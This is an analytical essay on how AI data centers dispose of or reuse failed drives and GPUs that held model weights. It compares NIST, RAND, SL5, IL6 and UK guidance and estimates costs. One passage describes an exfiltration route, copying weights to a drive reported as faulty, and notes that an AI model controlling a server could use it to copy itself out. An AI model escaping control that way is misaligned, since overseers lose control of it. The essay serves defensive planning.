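Some retired machines have been reused without their storage. Route Fifty (2015) describes PRObE, a program in New Mexico that passed old supercomputers on to researchers and students. It could never receive hard drives, flash memory or anything else that had stored data. Andree Jacobson, who helped run the program, said that most supercomputers otherwise went into "a big chipper" and that some people in government considered this a waste. An AI company could likewise sell the processors from its servers and shred the drives.

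### The argument for keeping drives in use

The Circular Drive Initiative, a group that promotes the reuse of storage, has made the most developed case against routine shredding. In *Data Sanitization for the Circular Economy*, Hands, Bangert and colleagues (2022) write that owners destroy most storage devices after their first use because of security concerns. They argue that purging, the stronger of NIST's two levels of wiping, makes destruction unnecessary. Several of them worked for drive makers or for companies that process used equipment, so they had a commercial interest in the question. But drive makers lose some sales when old drives stay in use, which makes their support for reuse more persuasive.

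NIST's purge and destroy levels are meant to defeat the same attacker, so shredding a properly purged drive adds no protection and wastes a working drive. Purging also reaches every cell, while a bad shredder may leave a whole chip intact.

A buyer also needs to know whether a used drive will last. The Circular Drive Initiative (2024) presented a grading tool that scores a drive on its remaining endurance, hours of use, errors and self-test results. The tool also checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware, which helps with security because an owner shouldn't trust an erase command in altered firmware.

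Reuse also avoids some of the emissions from mining materials and making new parts. Microsoft (2025) advises other data center operators to reuse parts inside the company first, because this lowers purchasing costs, supplier emissions and waiting times. At its Circular Centers, Microsoft sorts retired parts for internal reuse, sale, donation or recycling. It gives parts of data-bearing devices as an example of components it can't reuse or recycle, so its policy excludes the hardware that Hands and colleagues want to save.

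Prices in 2026 have strengthened the case for reuse. Because of the flash shortage, an owner that shreds working drives may have to pay several times their original price for new ones, if it can get them. GPUs cost far more per unit. At the eBay price for used A100s, shredding a server's eight GPUs would destroy up to about $50,000 of equipment, even though the GPUs' main memory held nothing readable.

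### Why some owners still refuse

The case for reuse depends on the erase command working as the manufacturer promises. Cigent's *Verified Storage Device Sanitization as a Reliable Alternative to Device Destruction* traces the US rules on destruction to studies in which the standard erase commands gave inconsistent results. Cigent, which sells secure storage products, thinks verified erasure has now solved this problem. Skeptics can reply that these checks still miss the spare flash, and that nobody appears to have repeated the San Diego tests on modern server drives.

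A broken shredder is also much easier to notice than a broken erase command. Anyone can see whether a drive is in pieces, but Drive B in the San Diego tests reported a successful erase with all its data still in place. A firmware fault in one drive probably affects every drive of the same model, so an owner could sell thousands of readable drives before anyone found out, and would then be unable to get them back.

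Drives can still be stolen on the way to the shredder, as they were at Kanagawa's contractor. Shredding on-site leaves less time for theft but doesn't prevent it entirely. However, such thefts usually involve a few drives at a time, and counting the drives at the shredder can reveal them.

The choice also depends on what the owner stands to lose. Suppose a used 7.68 TB drive is worth $2,000 and held a complete model that cost $78 million to train, which is RAND's figure for GPT-4. If the owner counts a leak as losing the full training cost, shredding is worthwhile whenever selling the drive carries more than a 1 in 39,000 chance of a leak.

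Now suppose that the erase command silently fails on one drive in a thousand. (The true rate is unknown.) The result depends heavily on the buyer:

| Situation | Chance of a leak | Expected loss per drive |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in a hundred searches the drive for data | 1 in 100,000 | $780 |
| An intelligence service buys and searches every drive | 1 in 1,000 | $78,000 |
| The same service, but a second, independent layer of encryption also has to fail (1 in 1,000) | 1 in 1,000,000 | $78 |

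The owner should sell the drive to an ordinary buyer but shred it if the buyer would be a determined state. A second layer of encryption makes selling reasonable even then, but only if it fails independently of the first. Two keys handled by the same faulty firmware would not meet that condition, while encryption by the server with a key kept on a separate machine probably would.

The training cost is a rough estimate of the loss from a theft. The owner still has its copy and can keep selling access to it, so its loss may be smaller than the training cost. If thieves could use the model to cause serious harm, the damage could be far greater, and much of it would fall on other people.

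If a server has held the weights of a leading model, there is a case for shredding its drives, since they make up a small part of an AI server's value. That case doesn't extend to the GPUs or ordinary memory modules, which are worth much more than the drives and hold nothing readable after an hour without power.

Owners can also reuse drives internally before shredding them. Large operators already move older AI chips to other internal work when new ones arrive, according to ITPro's *The long goodnight*. They could do the same with drives by purging each one and using it for less sensitive data in the same building. By the time the drive wears out, the model it once held may be obsolete, and the owner can shred the drive at almost no cost.

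## Security proposals for AI data centers: what they require of departing hardware

The main security proposals for AI data centers set strict rules for who and what may enter the building, but few for the parts that leave it. They give owners little guidance on whether to shred a drive or reuse it, and mostly rely on older government standards for repair and disposal.

### RAND's five security levels

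Most of the proposals build on the five security levels in RAND (2024), which rank systems by the attackers they can likely stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) covers amateurs, and SL2 covers most professional attackers who go after easy targets. SL3 extends this to criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, SL4 to most standard operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND lists minimum measures for each level as information for security teams, not as a complete standard.

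| Level | Measures that affect departing hardware |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Encrypt the weights on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Store weights only on servers, encrypt disks, hold all keys in a key-management system, keep track of network devices |
| SL3 | Keep weights on dedicated devices under central management, follow NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent |
| SL4 | Use confidential computing when available, log all physical access, ban other devices near the weights |

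RAND's overviews of the first three security levels mention disposal only once, at SL2, where the measure is "careful disposal of printed materials." Read literally, this does not cover drives that hold model weights.

The other measures do help, because keeping the weights on a few dedicated devices leaves the operator fewer drives to destroy, and encryption with keys stored off the drive protects a drive that no longer responds. But these measures work only if people follow them. Laptops leave the building far more often than servers do, yet in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart said that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

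SL3 covers disposal indirectly, through SP 800-171, NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The rules require contractors to sanitize or destroy media before disposal or reuse, and the second revision also requires them to remove such information from equipment before sending it out for repair. A company that applied these rules to its weights couldn't return a dead, unencrypted drive under an ordinary warranty.

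RAND also excludes insiders from the threats that SL2 covers, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that stops at SL2 may have no plan for a warehouse employee who diverts a failed drive.

### The SL5 Standard's rules for people and drives

The most detailed proposal for the top level, SL5, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. It wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the requirements.

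Under the draft, the developer's network has no connection to the outside world. The systems that directly use the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves," each inside a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and each organization sets its own limit. At one megabit per second, for example, copying out a 1 TB model would take 93 days.

The limit doesn't apply to a drive that someone carries out. A dishonest employee who can't send the weights over the network could copy them to a local drive, report the drive as faulty and wait for it to leave. Better network defenses make this route more attractive. Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models that try to copy themselves out as a threat, and a model that controlled a server could in principle use the same route.

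The draft also requires operators to use encrypted physical media with "appropriate physical safeguards" when an enclave has to send out more data than the limit allows. In one speculative example, a training run is split across several sites that exchange updates on such media once a day, so each site makes at least 365 shipments of model data a year. The draft does not specify how to erase or destroy the media when they wear out.

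Its access rules would prevent several of the thefts described earlier. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter the secure area unescorted. One of them must accompany anyone else, including vendors, at all times, and the company logs everything the escorted person does. Two authorized people must always be present. These rules would make it hard for a visiting technician to swap a healthy drive for a broken one or plug in a copying device.

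Escorting visitors would take little staff time. If an operator with 100,000 GPUs replaced two or three a day, and each visit took two escorts two hours, the total would be about ten staff hours a day.

But this protection doesn't cover hardware after it leaves the data center. The company interviews its most trusted staff and their references, and screens the staff again every 13 months. If it ships a failed drive to a repair depot, people who have passed none of these checks can handle the drive alone.

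### What leaves inside an accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection for AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) because the weights are unencrypted there during computation. When a chip detects tampering, it may respond by erasing sensitive data, among other measures. This could protect a key if someone opened a returned GPU. Erasure matters less for weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which should fade without power anyway, and a dead GPU may not be able to erase anything.

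NIST's original text for this control applies to a system's whole life, including maintenance and disposal, but the SL5 guidance mentions only design, manufacturing and integration.

Like the H100, each accelerator would also have a fused identity key to prove that it is genuine. This key leaves with the chip, so the operator should immediately remove a failed accelerator from its list of trusted devices, a step the draft doesn't mention. Otherwise, someone who repaired the chip and got it back into the building might be able to pass it off as one of the operator's own.

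Another requirement would protect most of the other hardware by keeping data encrypted outside the accelerator. The accelerator would decrypt the data internally and encrypt it again before sending it out. If this worked for all weights, the server's drives and ordinary memory would never hold a readable copy.

Accelerators on sale don't fully meet this requirement. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depends on the server's main processor, and makers of commercial accelerators don't try to defend against physical attacks. The accelerator itself will need unencrypted weights for some time because, according to Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, methods for computing on encrypted weights are not yet mature enough for large-scale use.

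### The missing entry for disposal

The SL5 draft is a supplement to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which has 20 families of controls. The draft includes controls from ten of them, but none from the maintenance or media protection families. It includes controls from the supply chain risk family, but not SR-12, which covers the disposal of components. The draft's list of open questions doesn't mention repair or disposal either.

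A reasonable explanation for this is that the first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, and a company can hire a shredding truck within weeks. Thiergart and colleagues also write that SL5 will need most of the controls from existing high-security baselines.

However, some disposal decisions take years. An operator gets better terms for keeping failed parts if it negotiates them before buying thousands of servers. The building needs space inside the secure area for spare parts and a disintegrator. Staff can remove a dead accelerator's flash chip without shredding the whole board only if the manufacturer designs the board to allow this. The draft already tells buyers to agree on security features with chipmakers before the design is final, and the same contracts could include disposal rules.

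### What the older controls require

The complete SL5 standard will build on Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, a website that lists the controls, IL6 combines four sets of rules, including FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the government's approval program for cloud services. FedRAMP High includes SP 800-53's controls on maintenance and disposal, which would apply to an AI server roughly as follows.

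| Control | What the organization must do | Effect on an AI server |
|---|---|---|
| MA-2, maintenance | Approve each removal for off-site repair and first erase the information it has specified | A dead drive with readable weights can't go to the vendor |
| MA-3, tools | Approve and monitor maintenance tools, and check, wipe or keep any that hold its data | A technician's laptop may have to stay |
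| MA-4, remote maintenance | Approve and monitor remote sessions, and close them afterwards | NVIDIA can't connect to the server without supervision |
| MA-5, technicians | Authorize technicians or supervise them | A visitor needs a competent escort |
| MP-6, media | Sanitize media before disposal, release or reuse | Drives need wiping or destruction |
| SR-12, components | Dispose of specified components by specified methods | GPUs and management controllers count if the company lists them |

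For technicians without the required clearance, the rule for high-impact systems is stricter than the SL5 escort rule. Before such a technician starts work, staff must clear the volatile memory and remove or disconnect the drives. If the drives are removed, the escort doesn't have to watch for the technician stealing one.

Several of these controls have blanks for the organization to fill in. It decides which information to erase before a repair (MA-2) and chooses the components and disposal methods that SR-12 covers. A company that listed only drives and forgot its switches and baseboard management controllers (BMCs) could still comply. A short SL5 entry that named each type of part and a method for it would close this gap.

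It is also uncertain how much of IL6 will carry over to SL5, which the *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as starting from IL6 but with different selections and new controls.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that the most common security standards were not written with AI training in mind. It advises starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems. These general standards cover disposal more completely than the ones written for AI, and a failed drive poses much the same problem in an AI data center as in a bank.

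### NIST's draft on AI data centers

In NIST's July 2026 draft, Guo and Tomlinson analyze only the computing environment. They leave the building, the supply chain and the staff to a separate initiative, and they don't list repair or disposal among their proposed solutions.

The proposals discuss hardware failures at some length as a threat to continuous operation. They recommend software that works around the fault, so that the storage system keeps working when a disk fails and the remaining servers redo the work lost when a GPU fails. They don't cover what happens to the broken disk or GPU afterward.

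Guo and Tomlinson want a chain of custody for data, from the moment an operator collects it to its influence on a model's weights. This is demanding because training blends billions of pieces of text. They don't ask for a record of where each drive went, though that would be much easier to keep.

One of the proposals' warnings does apply to repairs. Malicious firmware can survive replacing the disk and reinstalling the operating system, so operators should be careful with refurbished parts.

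### Data centers that need fewer repairs

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. Data moves between their separate parts through one-way links, the software is fixed, and physical access is restricted. RAND says operators could build these facilities now with proven technology. Because of the restrictions, it recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

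Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, reached similar conclusions in a design exercise. They removed every step and feature they could, then chose special-purpose equipment, restricted physical inputs and very few people on site. They also accepted a system that works intermittently and tolerates delays.

Disposal would be much easier if operators could wait to replace failed hardware. An operator could switch off a failed server, leave it in its rack and run the model on the others. Once or twice a year, staff could remove all the broken hardware under close supervision and destroy it the same day. A commercial service that needs every GPU can't wait that long.

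*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system designed to let outsiders check what an AI data center is computing without learning its secrets. Its rule is even stricter. Confidential data never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form, so even a properly encrypted drive couldn't go back to its manufacturer. The operator also wipes memory as a safeguard.

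More standards are in development. The program of a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, a general framework for AI data center standards, and an adaptation of the US intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms. Any of these standards could still include rules for departing hardware.

### What developers and the UK government have said

No leading AI developer appears to have published what it does with a failed drive or GPU that held weights. OpenAI came closest in its 2024 post *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. It expected AI data centers to need protections including two-person rules, data destruction requirements and a ban on data-bearing devices entering or leaving. The post did not describe OpenAI's own practice.

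Google DeepMind's models run in Google's data centers, so Google's erasure checks and crusher rooms presumably cover its drives.

In its 2026 report on research ideas, RAND suggests that most leading developers might already have the measures for the lower security levels. For departing hardware, those measures would be encrypted disks and careful shredding of paper. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though Thiergart and colleagues note that these contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

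Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers and operators should securely delete the relevant data and configuration details when they retire a model, and securely dispose of models and training data when they transfer ownership. The European standards body ETSI adopted the same disposal principle in its technical specification TS 104 223.

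Both duties begin when a company decides to retire or transfer a model. If a drive fails while the model is still in service, neither duty applies, so the company could follow the code and still send the drive to a depot.

### The price of letting nothing leave

A rule that no hardware leaves the secure area intact is simple to enforce. A guard doesn't need to know what a part does, and nobody has to judge whether a controller card might contain a piece of a weight file. Microsoft already has such a rule for failed storage devices, but extending it to GPUs costs far more.

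The cost depends mainly on the price of a GPU and how many fail. An H100 costs $30,000 to $40,000, according to a talk at SoCal Linux Expo (2026). At $35,000 each, an operator's 100,000 GPUs would cost $3.5 billion. The table uses the earlier assumption that one in ten GPU faults ends in a return, and spreads the lost resale value over five years.

| Hardware the operator keeps | Number | Value of each | Cost per year |
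|---|---|---|---|
| Failed solid-state drives in servers | About 460 a year | $2,000 | $0.9 million |
| Failed GPUs | 900 a year | $35,000 | $32 million |
| Retired GPUs, with their servers | 100,000 after five years | $6,200 | $124 million |

The number of drives comes from Meta's records of interrupted training jobs, so it leaves out shared storage. The value of a retired GPU is the asking price in the eBay listing for used A100s. Selling 100,000 GPUs at once would probably bring in less per GPU.

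The estimate for failed GPUs is the least certain. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, an online primer, gives a failure rate of roughly 9% a year, close to the higher rate from Meta. If every failure required a replacement, the operator would keep 9,000 failed GPUs a year at a cost of $315 million. The cost would also rise if NVIDIA replaced GPUs only as part of a larger assembly.

An operator can pay for each GPU it keeps or buy comprehensive media retention for the whole server. The only listed price for that service is about $103,000 for an eight-GPU server, roughly the price of three GPUs at $35,000 each. Over five years, such a server would have 3.6 GPU failures at a rate of 9% a year, but only 0.36 at the lower rate in the table. The service is therefore worth its listed price only if failures are common, though a large customer could probably negotiate a discount.

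**Spare parts** are a smaller expense. A high-security site may not be able to install a replacement as soon as NVIDIA delivers it. Thiergart and colleagues call for inspecting critical hardware before its first use, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. If inspection takes two weeks, an operator that replaces 900 GPUs a year needs about 50 spares to be 99% sure of not running out. If new GPUs take three months to arrive, it needs about 260, which would cost $9 million. This is mostly a one-time purchase, since the operator will eventually use the spares.

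The cost of **slower diagnosis** is harder to estimate. If a large customer keeps all its broken GPUs, NVIDIA can't examine them and may take longer to notice a defect that affects thousands of other GPUs. SoCal Linux Expo gives a price of $5 to $12 per GPU-hour, so a fault that stops a job on 2,048 GPUs wastes $10,000 to $25,000 an hour. If the fault recurs and stops the job for three or four hours in total, it wastes more than the price of the faulty GPU.

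The operator can reduce this problem by sending error logs, which are small enough to check before they leave. It could also give NVIDIA's engineers a test bench inside the secure area, where they would work under escort. Their test equipment might then have to stay as well.

Keeping the failed drives is easy to justify because it costs about $1 million a year, or 0.03% of the price of the GPUs, and the drives are the parts most likely to hold a complete model. Keeping the failed GPUs costs over 30 times as much and protects against an attack on HBM that nobody has demonstrated. An operator that expects to be a top target for a state may still accept that cost, which is less than 1% of the price of its GPUs.

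Retired GPUs are the most expensive to hold back but also the easiest to release safely, because most still work and staff can wipe their memory before cutting the power.
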